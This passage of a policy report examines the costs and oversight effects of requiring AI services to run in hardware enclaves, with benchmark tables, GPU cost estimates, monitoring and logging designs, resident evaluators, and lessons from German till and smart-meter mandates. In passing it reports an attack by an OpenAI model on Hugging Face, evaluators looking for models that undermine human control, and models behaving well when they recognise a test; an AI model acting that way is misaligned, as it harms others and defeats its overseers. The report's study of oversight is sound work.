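| Asad and Grunseid | 4 or 8 B200s | Tuned inference, 229 billion weights | 1.5–3% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Inference on standard SGLang, 8 billion weights | 34–39% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Training, 41–43 billion weights | Steps take 10–13% longer |
| Verma and Drean | 1 to 8 B300s | Inference with various programs | About 1% to 118% more delay per token |
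| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s or 8 B300s | Fine-tuning, 31 and 70 billion weights | 18–32% lower throughput |
| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | Inference on standard vLLM, 26–35 billion weights | 13–27% less output |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Inference, 7 and 30 billion weights | 10–17% less output |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Inference on patched SGLang, 397 billion weights | 1–7.5% less output |
| Park and Thans | AMD and Intel servers with NVIDIA GPUs | Inference in large batches | 1–13% overhead with vLLM, 3–66% with SGLang |

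Wang and colleagues report that an ordinary server's output is 11.5% to 20.2% higher than a confidential server's, so a company would need that much extra capacity to make up the difference. This means a confidential server produces 10% to 17% less than an ordinary one.

Software explains much of the spread. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the loss on one model by changing one vLLM setting, and more with a patch of about 30 lines. Unmodified programs will run in confidential mode, which NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises as needing "No Code Changes", but NVIDIA's own benchmark used patched software. NVIDIA also ran its ordinary server without an optional memory feature, which may have made the gap look a little smaller.

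The workload matters almost as much. In one series of Asad and Grunseid's tests, the loss fell from 14% for answers of 256 tokens to about 1% for answers of 2,048. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing a prompt, and a longer answer spreads the resulting delay over more tokens. The slowdown is also smaller on busy servers. When Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, on eight B300s with standard vLLM, the delay per token rose by 118% for a single short request and by 49% for 32 simultaneous requests with long prompts.

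Confidential mode makes some time-saving techniques much less attractive. Speculative decoding, in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them together, raised the overhead on a single Blackwell GPU from between 21% and 26% to about 70%, because it involves more traffic between the processor and the GPU. Services that keep swapping models in and out of GPU memory also do badly. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) reports that their throughput was 45% to 70% higher without confidential mode, so confidential mode reduced it by 31% to 41%.

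A popular chatbot that gives long answers to thousands of simultaneous users should therefore fall near the bottom of the range if its engineers tune the software. A service that answers one person at a time as fast as possible, or offers hundreds of rarely used models, would lose more.

Many of the people publishing these numbers work for companies that benefit if enclave overhead looks low. Tinfoil, where Verma and Drean work, and Phala, where Yin and Wang work, sell enclave services, as Confidential.ai appears to, and NVIDIA sells the chips. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark that Phala presents as its own research, put the overhead of typical inference below 7%. However, Tinfoil and Phala have also published some very unflattering results. Park and Thans, whose co-authors are at Virginia Tech and MIT, have no obvious stake.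 Their reported losses also start at 1% but run as high as 66%, which suggests that low losses are achievable but not guaranteed.

Each of these inference tests ran on a single server. Very large models may need several, and the slowdown could then be much larger. On Asad and Grunseid's machine, confidential mode stopped the network card from reading GPU memory directly, so data for another server had to pass through the processor and the slow encrypted buffer. Many large services use one group of machines to process prompts and another to generate answers, with heavy traffic between them. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure that arrangement. NVIDIA promises "near-unencrypted performance" across a whole Rubin rack, which would avoid the problem for models that fit in one rack.

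### How many more chips?

If confidential mode reduces each GPU's output by a fraction *x*, a fleet of *N* GPUs does the work of only *N*(1 − *x*). To get back to its old output, the company needs this many more:

extra GPUs = *N* × *x* ÷ (1 − *x*)

A 20% loss therefore takes 25% more GPUs, because the new ones are slower too. For a company with 100,000 GPUs, all of them busy:

| Loss of output | Extra GPUs | Cost to buy and install | Or cost per year of ownership |
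|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,093 | $244 million | $63 million |
| 10% | 11,111 | $877 million | $225 million |
| 20% | 25,000 | $2.0 billion | $506 million |
| 35% | 53,846 | $4.2 billion | $1.1 billion |

The purchase prices come from Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), which examined recent orders for racks of 72 GB300 GPUs, the rack version of the B300. A rack cost just under $5 million, or $5.68 million (about $79,000 per GPU) once installed in an existing data centre. The yearly figures use an estimate in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* that a large cloud company pays $2.31 an hour for each GB300 it owns. That rate already includes the purchase price, spread over the chip's life, so adding the two columns would count the purchase price twice.

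Renting costs far more. IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price 2026* (2025) cites one rental index that put a B300 at $6.71 an hour on 10 October 2026. At that price, renting 25,000 extra GPUs would cost about $1.5 billion a year.

Some developers now plan gigawatt-scale data centres. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site filled with the earlier GB200 racks costs $8.5 million per megawatt per year, including buildings, land and electricity. If costs rise in proportion to size, making up a 3% loss at such a site would cost about $260 million a year, and making up a 20% loss would cost about $2.1 billion.

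A company that couldn't get more chips would have to serve fewer users or wait. If its computing power doubles every year, a 3% loss sets it back by 16 days and a 20% loss by about four months. Four months is a long time in a race between frontier developers, although a mandate would delay every developer it covered.

These calculations overstate the cost for lightly loaded servers. When Yin and Wang sent a B300 about one request a second, it handled only 1.1% less in confidential mode, because the links were idle most of the time. But companies buy enough chips for their busiest hours, so the cost to a large service depends on the loss under full load.

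Training would be more expensive. If each step takes 13% longer, a 100-day run takes 113 days, or the company can use about 13% more GPUs to finish on time. The losses in speed that Verma and Drean measured would require 22% to 47% more GPUs. They tested fine-tuning, and the highest figures came from a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights, so the GPUs do less arithmetic between delays. No one has published a comparable test of frontier training on tens of thousands of GPUs.

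### Replacing chips and rewriting software

Replacing chips that lack a confidential mode could cost more than the slowdown. Suppose 55% of the company's 100,000 accelerators can't comply, matching the earlier middle estimate for the world. Buying and installing 55,000 GB300s would cost about $4.3 billion.

The company would have spent much of that money anyway, since accelerators last only about five years. If the old chips are halfway through their lives and cost as much as the new ones, the company loses only the unused half of their value, or about $2.2 billion. It could reduce this loss by moving the old chips to work the law doesn't cover or selling them to someone exempt. New chips are also faster, so it would need fewer of them. Letting the old chips wear out first would avoid nearly all of this cost.

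Prices may rise in the meantime. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that works out to about $108,000 per GPU before installation.

Companies that use Google's or Amazon's accelerators might also have to rewrite programs they have spent years adapting to those chips. Even on NVIDIA's hardware, engineers would need to patch the serving software, test it and repeat the work for each new version. Loading a model can also be slow. Yin and Wang's confidential B300 took 287 seconds to load a model with 120 billion weights using vLLM's usual method, and 8.4 seconds using their improved loader. The slow method wastes less than 0.05% of the time of a server that restarts once a week, but it matters much more to a company that starts extra servers whenever demand jumps.

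A large developer has a strong financial incentive to do this work well. By the figures above, cutting the loss from 20% to 3% on 100,000 GPUs saves about $440 million a year. Less than three months of those savings would pay for a hundred engineers at $1 million each. The owner of eight GPUs would save about $35,000 a year from the same improvement, which wouldn't pay for one engineer. Small operators will have to wait for the patches to reach the standard software.

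### Keys, reviews and delays

Checking attestations hardly slows a service down because, according to NVIDIA, it typically happens only once, at start-up. But someone has to run the system that checks them and releases the keys. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees. At an assumed $300,000 each per year, that comes to $1.5 million a year, plus the cost of backup systems in case the main one fails while servers are restarting.

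An approved-software rule would add the cost of reviews. The earlier estimate for one chatbot service was 208 approvals a year. If each took five engineer-days, as checking Meta's fixes did, and an engineer-day cost $2,500, the reviews would cost $2.6 million a year. That is about 0.1% of the $2 billion it costs to own 100,000 GPUs for a year.

Waiting for the regulator's approval could easily cost a company more than the reviews themselves. If engineers found a way to do the same work with 5% less computing power and approval took two weeks, the delay would waste about $3.9 million of computing capacity. Delaying a new model could cost far more in lost sales, particularly if foreign competitors could release theirs immediately.

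### The hospital with one server

A hospital that runs its own model on one eight-GPU server might pay nothing for the slowdown. If the server is never more than 60% busy, it can lose 20% of its capacity and still keep up. The hospital's problem would be the fixed costs, which don't depend on how many GPUs it has.

IntuitionLabs puts the price of an eight-GPU H200 server at about $315,000, or $63,000 a year over five years. There seem to be no published estimates of what an enclave mandate would cost small operators, so this report assumes $250,000 a year for part of an engineer's time, a key service and a yearly audit. That would raise the hospital's annual bill from $63,000 to $313,000, about a fivefold increase. The same $250,000 would add about 0.01% to the large developer's costs.

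Universities and young companies often have older equipment. A laboratory with eight A100 servers, which predate NVIDIA's first confidential mode, would need about $2.5 million to replace them one for one with H200 servers. It might need fewer of the faster machines, but few laboratories could raise even half that sum at short notice, so many would stop running covered models themselves.

Small operators could instead rent from a provider that has already done the work and can spread the fixed costs across many customers. Renting might be cheap, and for some it would be more secure than what they have now. It would also make them more dependent on large cloud companies, and a hospital may have bought its own server to keep patients' records in the building.

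A regulator could reduce these costs substantially without exempting anyone, by approving a standard software package that thousands of small operators could install unchanged and by paying for a shared key service. An operator would then need its own review only if it modified the package. Exempting models below a certain size would be simpler still for an operator such as a hospital with a small model.

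### What would companies get in return?

AI companies would recover some of the cost through extra sales to customers who insist on running a model on their own machines, and to banks, hospitals and governments that hesitate to send their data to an AI company. If computing makes up half the price of a service, a 3% loss of output raises the price by about 1.5%, and a 20% loss raises it by 12.5%. A customer with sensitive records might well accept the first increase, and perhaps the second if the alternative were not using AI.

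Protection against theft is worth more as models become more expensive. The cost of frontier training has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, according to Epoch AI research cited by VentureBeat. Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $1 billion. If enclaves reduced output by 3%, the extra GPUs would cost $63 million a year, so enclaves would pay for themselves through security alone if they cut the yearly chance of theft by about six percentage points. If they reduced output by 20%, they would have to cut that chance by about 51 points, which is hardly plausible.

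But companies can already get these benefits without a law, and some do. A mandate would mostly affect companies that have considered the same costs and decided against using enclaves. It would also weaken early adopters' sales advantage, since every competitor would soon offer the same protection. On the other hand, if every large developer had to use enclaves, chip makers and software projects would have much more reason to fix the delays, and costs would probably fall for everyone.

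The developer's calculation also leaves out harm to other people. If thieves use a stolen model for cyberattacks, most of the damage falls on the victims of those attacks, so the developer may spend less on security than would be best for society. That harm is much harder to estimate than the price of a GPU, but it is the main economic reason to require enclaves at companies that wouldn't choose to use them.

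## Would enclaves make oversight easier or harder?

Enclaves would make it easier to check which software an AI company runs and harder to see what people do with it. The net effect on oversight would depend mainly on what the law required the software inside the enclave to record.

### What would cloud companies stop seeing?

Many proposals for regulating AI count on cloud companies to notice misuse, because so much AI work runs on rented machines. Under the scheme in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), cloud companies would keep records on large customers, check what those customers say about their work, and cut off any that break the rules. Banks already do something similar. An enclave would hide only part of what a cloud company can see:

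| Information | Ordinary rented machine | Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is, what it rents and for how long | Visible | Visible |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Visible | Visible, though encryption hides the content |
| How hard each GPU's cores and memory are working | Some cloud companies collect it | Mostly hidden |
| The customer's code, data and prompts | Technically within reach, but cloud companies normally don't look | Hidden |

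Enclaves would mostly remove a regulator's option of ordering cloud companies to inspect customers' code or data, which the companies don't normally do. The companies would still have other useful records. Ansari describes a proposal in which they count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold, without looking at the data. This should work well for large training runs but is less promising for misuse of a finished model. Someone searching software for weaknesses might use unusual amounts of inference, but according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), it is uncertain whether a cloud company would notice.

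The bigger loss of oversight could be at the AI developer. A company that runs its own chatbot can normally read the prompts, and its safety staff can use them to find fraudsters and hackers. WhatsApp's enclaves are designed to prevent that, but a law requiring enclaves wouldn't have to. Although the hardware keeps the operator out, approved software could still send every prompt to the developer's safety team, and the attestation would let users confirm that it did.

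### Filters and logs inside the enclave

Gloria Z argues that a service can be private and still prevent misuse if the attested software does the monitoring. Suppose a user asks a private chatbot how to make a nerve agent. A system along these lines would work as follows:

1. The software checks that the user is allowed to use the service. A cryptographic proof of age, for example, can do this without revealing the user's name.
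2. A filter inside the enclave reads the prompt.
3. If the filter finds a problem, the software sends the conversation to a second enclave, where another AI system decides what to do about it.
4. The software records the time and the computing power used, and regularly adds a summary to a tamper-evident log.

An inspector can confirm that every prompt went through the filter by reviewing the software and checking the attestations, without reading the prompts.

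The filter will still make mistakes. Suppose the service handles ten million conversations a day, of which ten are dangerous. If the filter catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it flags nine dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the second system dismisses 99% of the harmless ones, about 100 remain. Either people read those 100 harmless conversations, or the service suspends or reports users without human review.

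Monitoring of this kind also finds only what its designers thought to look for. When safety staff with ordinary logs learn of a new trick, they can search old conversations for it. They can also notice that 50 accounts have each asked for one innocent-looking part of a dangerous recipe. An enclave could compare accounts too, but someone would have to write the rule in advance and get the new version approved. Staff couldn't see the prompts the filter missed, so they would have to improve it using test prompts and users' complaints.

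### When investigators need the content

After a serious incident, investigators want to know what the model was asked and what it did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read thousands of logs while helping investigate an attack by an OpenAI model on Hugging Face, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

Some private services would keep no such logs, so they would have none to hand over if a court ordered it. Prem (2026), which sells enclave services, says it wipes data from memory as soon as a request ends. Seizing the server wouldn't help, because NVIDIA's GPUs destroy their memory keys when the virtual machine shuts down, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain. Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* promises only that the company can't access users' content "during normal operation".

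The law could therefore require the enclave to keep something:

| What the enclave keeps | What investigators could learn | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Account, time and model version | Who used the system and when | Reveals habits, but no content |
| The same, plus a hash of each conversation | Whether a conversation that someone produces is genuine | Little more |
| Flagged conversations | What the filter noticed | Exposes some innocent users |
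| Every conversation, encrypted | Everything, if the key holders agree | Exposes everyone if the key holders abuse their power |

A complete record of conversations would be easy to store. At 20 kilobytes each, ten million conversations a day add up to six terabytes in a month, which fits on one large disk. The hard part is deciding who holds the key. Several parties could each hold a share of the key, so that none could read the record alone. Attestation couldn't prove that the operator had deleted old copies, so the key holders would have to destroy each day's key on a fixed schedule.

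The law should set different record-keeping rules for different uses of AI. It could require complete logs when a developer's AI agents work on the developer's own code, because little personal privacy is at stake. For private chats, keeping basic records and flagged conversations for a limited time seems a better balance between privacy and oversight, although investigators would sometimes lack the evidence they wanted.

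### The instruments that go dark

Confidential mode also removes technical tools, including the performance counters that a regulator might use to measure computing. These counters can leak secrets because a processor may do slightly different work for different data. Gloria Z cites attacks called CounterSEVeillance that exploited this.

NVIDIA has chosen to hide the H100's internal state from the host computer in confidential mode. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that tried to read all of the chip's control registers from the host, as an operator trying to spy on the chip might. In normal mode, 7.94% of the fields returned values. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, 1,042 fields (0.02%) returned another value, and the rest returned errors.

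Even engineers running software inside the enclave lose some measurement tools. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiler stopped recording the GPU's activity, and that a standard way of timing GPU work could give negative durations. NVIDIA restricts both deliberately because precise timings can reveal protected data. Asad and Grunseid could still measure total output, trace commands on the CPU side and use another clock. Confidential mode barely changed how much energy the GPUs used, so a regulator's power meters would still be useful.

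NVIDIA offers a developer mode that keeps the encryption but switches the counters back on. A GPU in this mode fails attestation, according to NVIDIA's release notes. This restriction is sensible for a live service, where counters could expose users' data. A regulator could allow developer mode on test machines that handle only invented prompts, but would still need the protected counter described earlier to measure live use.

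### Studying a model from the inside

A model may behave well because it recognises a test, so auditors also want to study its internal activity. Developers rarely let them, for fear of leaking the weights or the design. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes an enclave that runs a program the auditor and developer have both agreed on and releases only the results.

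The earlier *Attestable Audits* prototype did this for a small model's answers. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has now done it for a large model's internal activity, using Tinfoil's enclaves and a research tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. The model, GLM-5.1, has about 744 billion weights, about 50 times as many as the biggest model in the KNOX experiments, and ran on eight H200 GPUs.

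The research tool took 33% to 38% longer to run in an enclave than outside one, compared with about 5% to 7% longer for ordinary inference. The tool copies out data after each layer of the model, so the GPU can't replay a recorded sequence of commands and the processor has to send each command separately over the slow encrypted link. In one set of runs, a task took 0.45 seconds normally, 1.57 seconds with the tool and 2.17 seconds with the tool in an enclave, so the tool added more time than the enclave did. Verma and Drean found that running without recorded commands added 25 to 35 percentage points to the enclave's overhead. Programmers could reduce the delay by recording commands for every layer except the ones under study, but Pour Demain's trial didn't test this.

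That delay is tolerable for an audit, since two weeks of computation would become less than three. Being limited to an agreed program is a more serious restriction, because researchers often find out what to look for by exploring, and a developer might want to approve each new experiment. The developer would also have to limit how much internal data left the clean room, because enough of it could help someone copy the model. The trial didn't test how a developer would handle this, because GLM-5.1's weights are already public.

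### The regulator's own bill

A regulator would need people to review software, run the verification service, visit data centres and test chips. There seems to be no published estimate of the cost. The estimate below assumes ten large AI services like the chatbot in the earlier examples, which together need about 2,080 approvals a year, and employees who each work 220 days a year.

| Work | Staff | Basis |
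|---|---|---|
| Reviewing software | 29 | Half a day for each of 1,040 routine patches, five days for each of 1,040 other updates, and a yearly 60-day review of each service |
| Running the verification and key service | 20 | Two people on duty around the clock, plus ten engineers |
| Inspecting data centres | 18 | 50 sites, four visits a year, four inspectors for five days each |
| Testing chips and seals | 15 | One laboratory |
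| Law, enforcement and management | 25 | Assumed |
| Total | 107 | |

The staff would cost about $32 million a year, at $300,000 each including overheads. Laboratory equipment worth $20 million would add $4 million a year over five years. Buying 50 accelerators to take apart would cost another $4 million, and computing for the service and safety tests would cost perhaps $5 million. The total would be about $45 million a year. If reviewing the software took twice as long, the regulator would need 29 more people and about $9 million more.

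An enclave regulator would be a substantial agency by the standards of AI regulation. It would need about a fifth of the staff and a quarter of the budget of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. The bureau had fewer than 600 staff and a budget of about $191 million in 2024. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025 for all its work.

Funding the regulator shouldn't be a problem. A fee on covered companies could pay for it, and the fee should be small compared with the roughly $2 billion a year it costs to own 100,000 GPUs. Hiring would be harder. Few people know how to extract a key from a chip or find a gap in an attestation measurement, and AI companies and chip makers want to hire them too. A regulator could hire security firms for some of the work, but those firms may also work for the regulated companies.

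### What resident evaluators can see

Several AI companies have recently tried a different form of oversight, in which outside evaluators work in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. IT之家 reports that six people have company computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them and doesn't pay METR for the work.

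Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories, such as customers' data or details of its models' design. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Critics still see a possible conflict of interest. They point to problems in the auditing industry and want stronger government regulation.

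OpenAI has signed agreements with four assessors for narrower work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which researchers examine OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

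Resident evaluators and attestation answer quite different questions:

| Question | Attestation | Resident evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Did these 2,000 servers start with the approved filter? | Yes, if the hardware is sound | They can check some, usually with the company's tools |
| Is training teaching the model to deceive people? | No evidence | They can study training records and experiments |
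| Did staff ignore a warning? | No evidence | They can read messages and ask people |
| Does the company have undeclared chips? | No evidence | They may hear about them |
| Can the public check the answer? | Yes, if the company publishes the reports and code | People have to trust the evaluators |

Only resident evaluators can answer some of the most important questions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use, as on its model. Neither testing just before release nor a perfect record of attestations from the public service could have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

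Enclaves could reduce some of the weaknesses of resident evaluators. Six people can't watch thousands of servers, and they can't easily tell whether the system they have been shown is the one customers use. Attestation could show them whether it is. Access also doesn't guarantee good work, and Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stresses that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

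Evaluators would also cost less than the enclave regulator. At $300,000 per person, a team of six at each of five developers would cost $9 million a year, a fifth of the regulator's estimated cost. A government that could afford only one should probably choose the evaluators and make their access compulsory, because companies now decide whom to admit and for how long. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter, far more than a six-week pilot.

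### Who would gain power?

In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, Vipra warns of function creep, the spread of a tool beyond its original purpose. Police may adopt facial recognition to find missing children, for example, and end up using it for mass surveillance. An enclave mandate could expand in the same way. Once every large chatbot had to run a government-approved filter against weapons instructions, a later government could extend the filter to political topics by approving a new version, without requiring new hardware.

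Supporters reply that the alternatives are worse for privacy. In their essay for IFP, Ammann and Dalrymple argue that governments otherwise have to choose between intrusive oversight and hardly any. They compare hardware proofs to the odometer, which lets a seller prove how far a car has travelled without revealing where the owner went. Gloria Z adds that people could use attestation to check the government, by confirming that an official AI system isn't spying on them.

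These replies are convincing only if the regulator's powers are limited. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) acknowledges that some ways of verifying what chips do could lead to far-reaching control of them, and suggests designs in which companies send evidence voluntarily. A mandate would remove the safeguard of voluntary reporting, but it could still let the regulator receive attestations without giving it prompts, decryption keys or the power to switch off chips. The law could also list the permitted purposes of a filter and require the regulator to publish its rules. If only a confidential auditor saw the rules, the public would learn that the filter had changed but not how.

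Vipra also objects that hardware controls let chip companies or the US government decide how everyone else uses computers. Under a mandate, a start-up with a good new accelerator couldn't sell it to covered developers until the regulator accepted its attestations, and established chip makers might lobby for standards that only they could meet. Open technical standards and an independent appeal would help with both problems, but they would do less for other countries, which would still depend on American companies' root keys. Vipra expects this dependence to lead those countries to make their own chips, which would weaken the controls. The argument is mainly about US restrictions on exported chips, so it is a stronger objection to a treaty or a remote off-switch than to a domestic law that only requires companies to provide evidence.

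The last objection is that attestation could make an unsafe system look safe. Evidence from cloud computing gives this some support. Customers already buy enclaves so that they don't have to trust the cloud company, but *SoK* (2025), a review of confidential virtual machines from the leading cloud companies, found that they still had to, contrary to the companies' claims. Officials and journalists would be even less likely than those customers to read the technical details. A regulator should therefore avoid certifying a service as "safe". It could instead publish which version of a filter the service runs, how many dangerous requests that version stopped in tests, and which risks nobody tested.

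## What happened when other laws required certified hardware?

Germany has required certified security modules in tills and certified smart meters in homes. Finland has required health researchers to work in audited computing environments, and the European Union has required digital recorders in lorries. All four mandates ran late. The easiest way to cheat tills and lorry recorders has been to keep information from them, and governments can't say how much cheating remains.

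### Germany's tills

A restaurant can evade tax by deleting sales from its till. Before Germany changed the law, its federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, described software that replaced whole databases or reduced the recorded takings by a preset percentage. Two state finance ministries estimated the lost tax at up to €10 billion a year.

Parliament passed a law to fix this in December 2016. From January 2020, every electronic till needed a certified module that signs each sale as it happens, so that later changes can be detected. The module can be a memory card or a cloud service. Businesses also had to register their tills, and from 2018 tax inspectors could arrive unannounced.

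Germany required tills to use a certified security module. Its Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, set minimum requirements for the modules without prescribing a design. A manufacturer pays a laboratory to test its module, which takes much longer than the BSI's decision, usually made within three weeks of the final test report. The federal government told members of parliament in *Technische Umsetzung der Kassensicherungsverordnung* (2020) that the first provisional certificates came on 19 December 2019, less than two weeks before the requirement took effect. The finance ministry therefore told tax offices to overlook missing modules until the end of September 2020. Several makers of cloud modules expected to miss even that date, and most of them had applied only in the last quarter of 2019. Some tills that couldn't take a module were exempt until the end of 2022. Electronic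 registration of tills started in 2025, five years late.

The government had expected an upgrade to cost about €39 per till, including €10 for the module. Six business associations reported much higher costs in DIHK, BDI, ZDH, BDA, HDE and BGA's *Stellungnahme zur Evaluierung des Gesetzes zum Schutz vor Manipulationen an digitalen Grundaufzeichnungen* (2025):

| Cost per till | Government forecast | Retailers | Craft businesses |
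|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrading an old till | €39 | €302 | €373 |
| Buying a new one | €1,968 | €3,497 | €3,592 |

If all 1.7 million tills that the government thought upgradable had cost €302 each, the total would have been €513 million instead of the forecast €66 million. Small retailers paid more per till than chains did. Of the retailers who replied, 70% had had module outages. Most outages lasted one to four hours, but some lasted up to two weeks. The few retailers that counted unsigned sales put them at no more than 1% of the total. The associations concede that their surveys of retailers and of chamber members were not representative, and they have an interest in showing high costs. Still, the forecast was clearly too low, because it allowed €10 for a newly certified security device.

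### Who checked the tills?

The law's drafters assumed that inspectors would visit 2.4% of businesses a year, or about 190,000. The Bundesrechnungshof reported in May 2025 that inspectors had never made more than about 15,000 visits in a year. In some states they made only "light" visits, in which they didn't analyse the till's data. Visits rose to 19,080 in 2024, according to the Bundesregierung's *Erfassung elektronischer Aufzeichnungssysteme mit Technischer Sicherheitseinrichtung nach § 146a der Abgabenordnung* (2026). With 7.8 million businesses, that is about one visit per business every 400 years. A restaurant should expect one sooner, because many of the 7.8 million take little cash, but it may still close before it is inspected, since only about a third of the hospitality businesses founded in 2015 lasted five years.

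Staffing explains part of the shortfall. In Saxony, about 32 specialists did all the inspections, while 667 other tax auditors had the skills to do them but weren't assigned any, according to the Sächsischer Rechnungshof's *Jahresbericht 2023* (2023). In 2024 the federal finance ministry tried to work out targets with the states, which run the tax offices, but they couldn't agree on a definition of a cash business.

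Nobody knows whether the modules reduced fraud. The Bundesrechnungshof, Germany's federal audit office, still cites fraud rates of up to 80% in cash-heavy trades, but that figure doesn't come from measuring tills with modules. The federal government considers it impossible to estimate the extra tax because evasion is secret. A reply to the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, the city's parliament, shows that the city doesn't record how much extra tax its inspections bring in.

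The module also shares a gap with enclaves: it signs only the sales that the till sends to it. A business can ring up some customers on a second, undeclared till. The members of parliament who questioned the government in 2020 pointed out that dealers didn't have to report who had bought modules, so tax offices couldn't check whether a business had declared them all. A business could also legally use a cash drawer with no electronics. The Bundesfinanzministerium's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer Kassenpflicht, zur Bekämpfung von Steuerhinterziehung* (2026), a draft law from the finance ministry, counts 114,000 such drawers and 2.2 million electronic tills. The draft would make using or selling software that withholds data from the module punishable by up to five years in prison.

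beck-aktuell's *Maßnahme gegen Steuerhinterziehung* (2026) reports that Germany's cabinet approved a bill in September 2026 that would make electronic tills compulsory from 2028 for businesses with turnover above €100,000. Businesses with less than €12,000 a year in cash sales would be exempt. If parliament passes the bill, cash drawers will have stayed legal for the businesses it covers for eight years after the certified module became compulsory.

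An enclave regulator would have a much easier job in some ways. It would deal with a few large developers instead of millions of shops, and it could request attestations over a network, whereas an inspector has to collect a till's records. But software measurements are harder to interpret than signed sales, which always record an amount, a time and a tax rate. Reviewers have to work out what a measurement means for each new release.

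### The smart meters that stopped in court

Germany's smart-meter law made installation mandatory only once compliant hardware was available. A Bundestag paper explains that companies that run electricity meters had to start installing smart ones only after at least three independent manufacturers offered systems that met the legal standard and the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, had confirmed this. The rule was meant to prevent a monopoly and to avoid requiring companies to buy systems that weren't yet on sale.

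Installation should have begun in 2017, but the third manufacturer didn't get its certificate until the end of 2019. The BSI then issued its *Allgemeinverfügung zur Feststellung der technischen Möglichkeit zum Einbau intelligenter Messsysteme* (2020), which started the duty to install. About 50 metering companies and a firm that sold other kinds of meter challenged the order.

On 4 March 2021 the higher administrative court in Münster found in urgent proceedings that the order was probably unlawful. According to the court's press release, quoted in Betriebskosten aktuell (2021), the meters on the market did not meet the legal requirements. They fell short on interoperability, the ability to work with other companies' equipment. The BSI had certified the meters' security but had accepted less interoperability than the law required, and the court held that the agency could not relax that requirement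 through its own technical guideline.

The ruling let companies install other meters for the time being. It also left unclear whether the smart meters already in people's homes were legal, so the economics ministry drafted an amendment to legalise them. Germany's consumer federation, vzbv, objected in *Verbraucher für mangelhafte Smart Meter nicht länger zur Kasse bitten* (2021) that customers would keep paying for deficient devices. The law let operators charge a household using 6,000 to 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year up to €100 annually. The engineering association VDE described the government's response as a phased plan with an additional certification process. The BSI later withdrew its order, which ended the lawsuits, according to stadt+werk's *BSI kippt Markterklärung*. In 2023 a new law restarted the programme and dropped the three-manufacturer condition.

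The same condition would delay an enclave mandate for some time, because NVIDIA is still the only established supplier of accelerators with a confidential mode. A regulator that wanted three suppliers would have to wait or accept weaker substitutes, and accepting weaker substitutes is roughly what got the BSI into trouble. Starting with one supplier would avoid the wait but give NVIDIA enormous power over prices.

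We can learn little about cheating from this comparison, because metering companies had no particular reason to falsify readings. The dispute was over whether they had to buy the devices at all. AI developers could bring the same kind of case, and they have far more money for lawyers.

### Finland's secure environments for health data

Finland approves computing environments rather than particular chips. Under a 2019 law, researchers with a permit for individual health records generally have to analyse them in an audited, secure environment, and only anonymised results may leave it. The permit authority, Findata, handles requests that combine records from several organisations. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Health promised that researchers would get data faster.

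Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health gave users an extra year to comply, as it announced in *Transition period for Act on Secondary Use of Health and Social Data*. It argued that secure environments help prevent misconduct and would give Finland a competitive edge. The requirement applied to permit applications made from 1 May 2022, and the University of Eastern Finland told its researchers that they could continue existing projects in their old environments.

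Many researchers think the law made their work harder. Brück, Sanmark and colleagues (2024), in *European health regulations reduce registry-based research*, counted the study permits that Finnish university hospitals granted from 2014 to 2023 and those that Findata granted from 2020. They conclude that regulation has reduced this kind of research. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of the secure environments, because the law also changed who grants permits, and the pandemic disrupted hospitals in the same years. ICT&health's *Finnish success formula for secure data sharing in healthcare* is much more positive about the system and reports that Findata receives about 300 applications a year, a third of them from the private sector. The number of applications shows demand, but not how many projects researchers abandoned or moved abroad.

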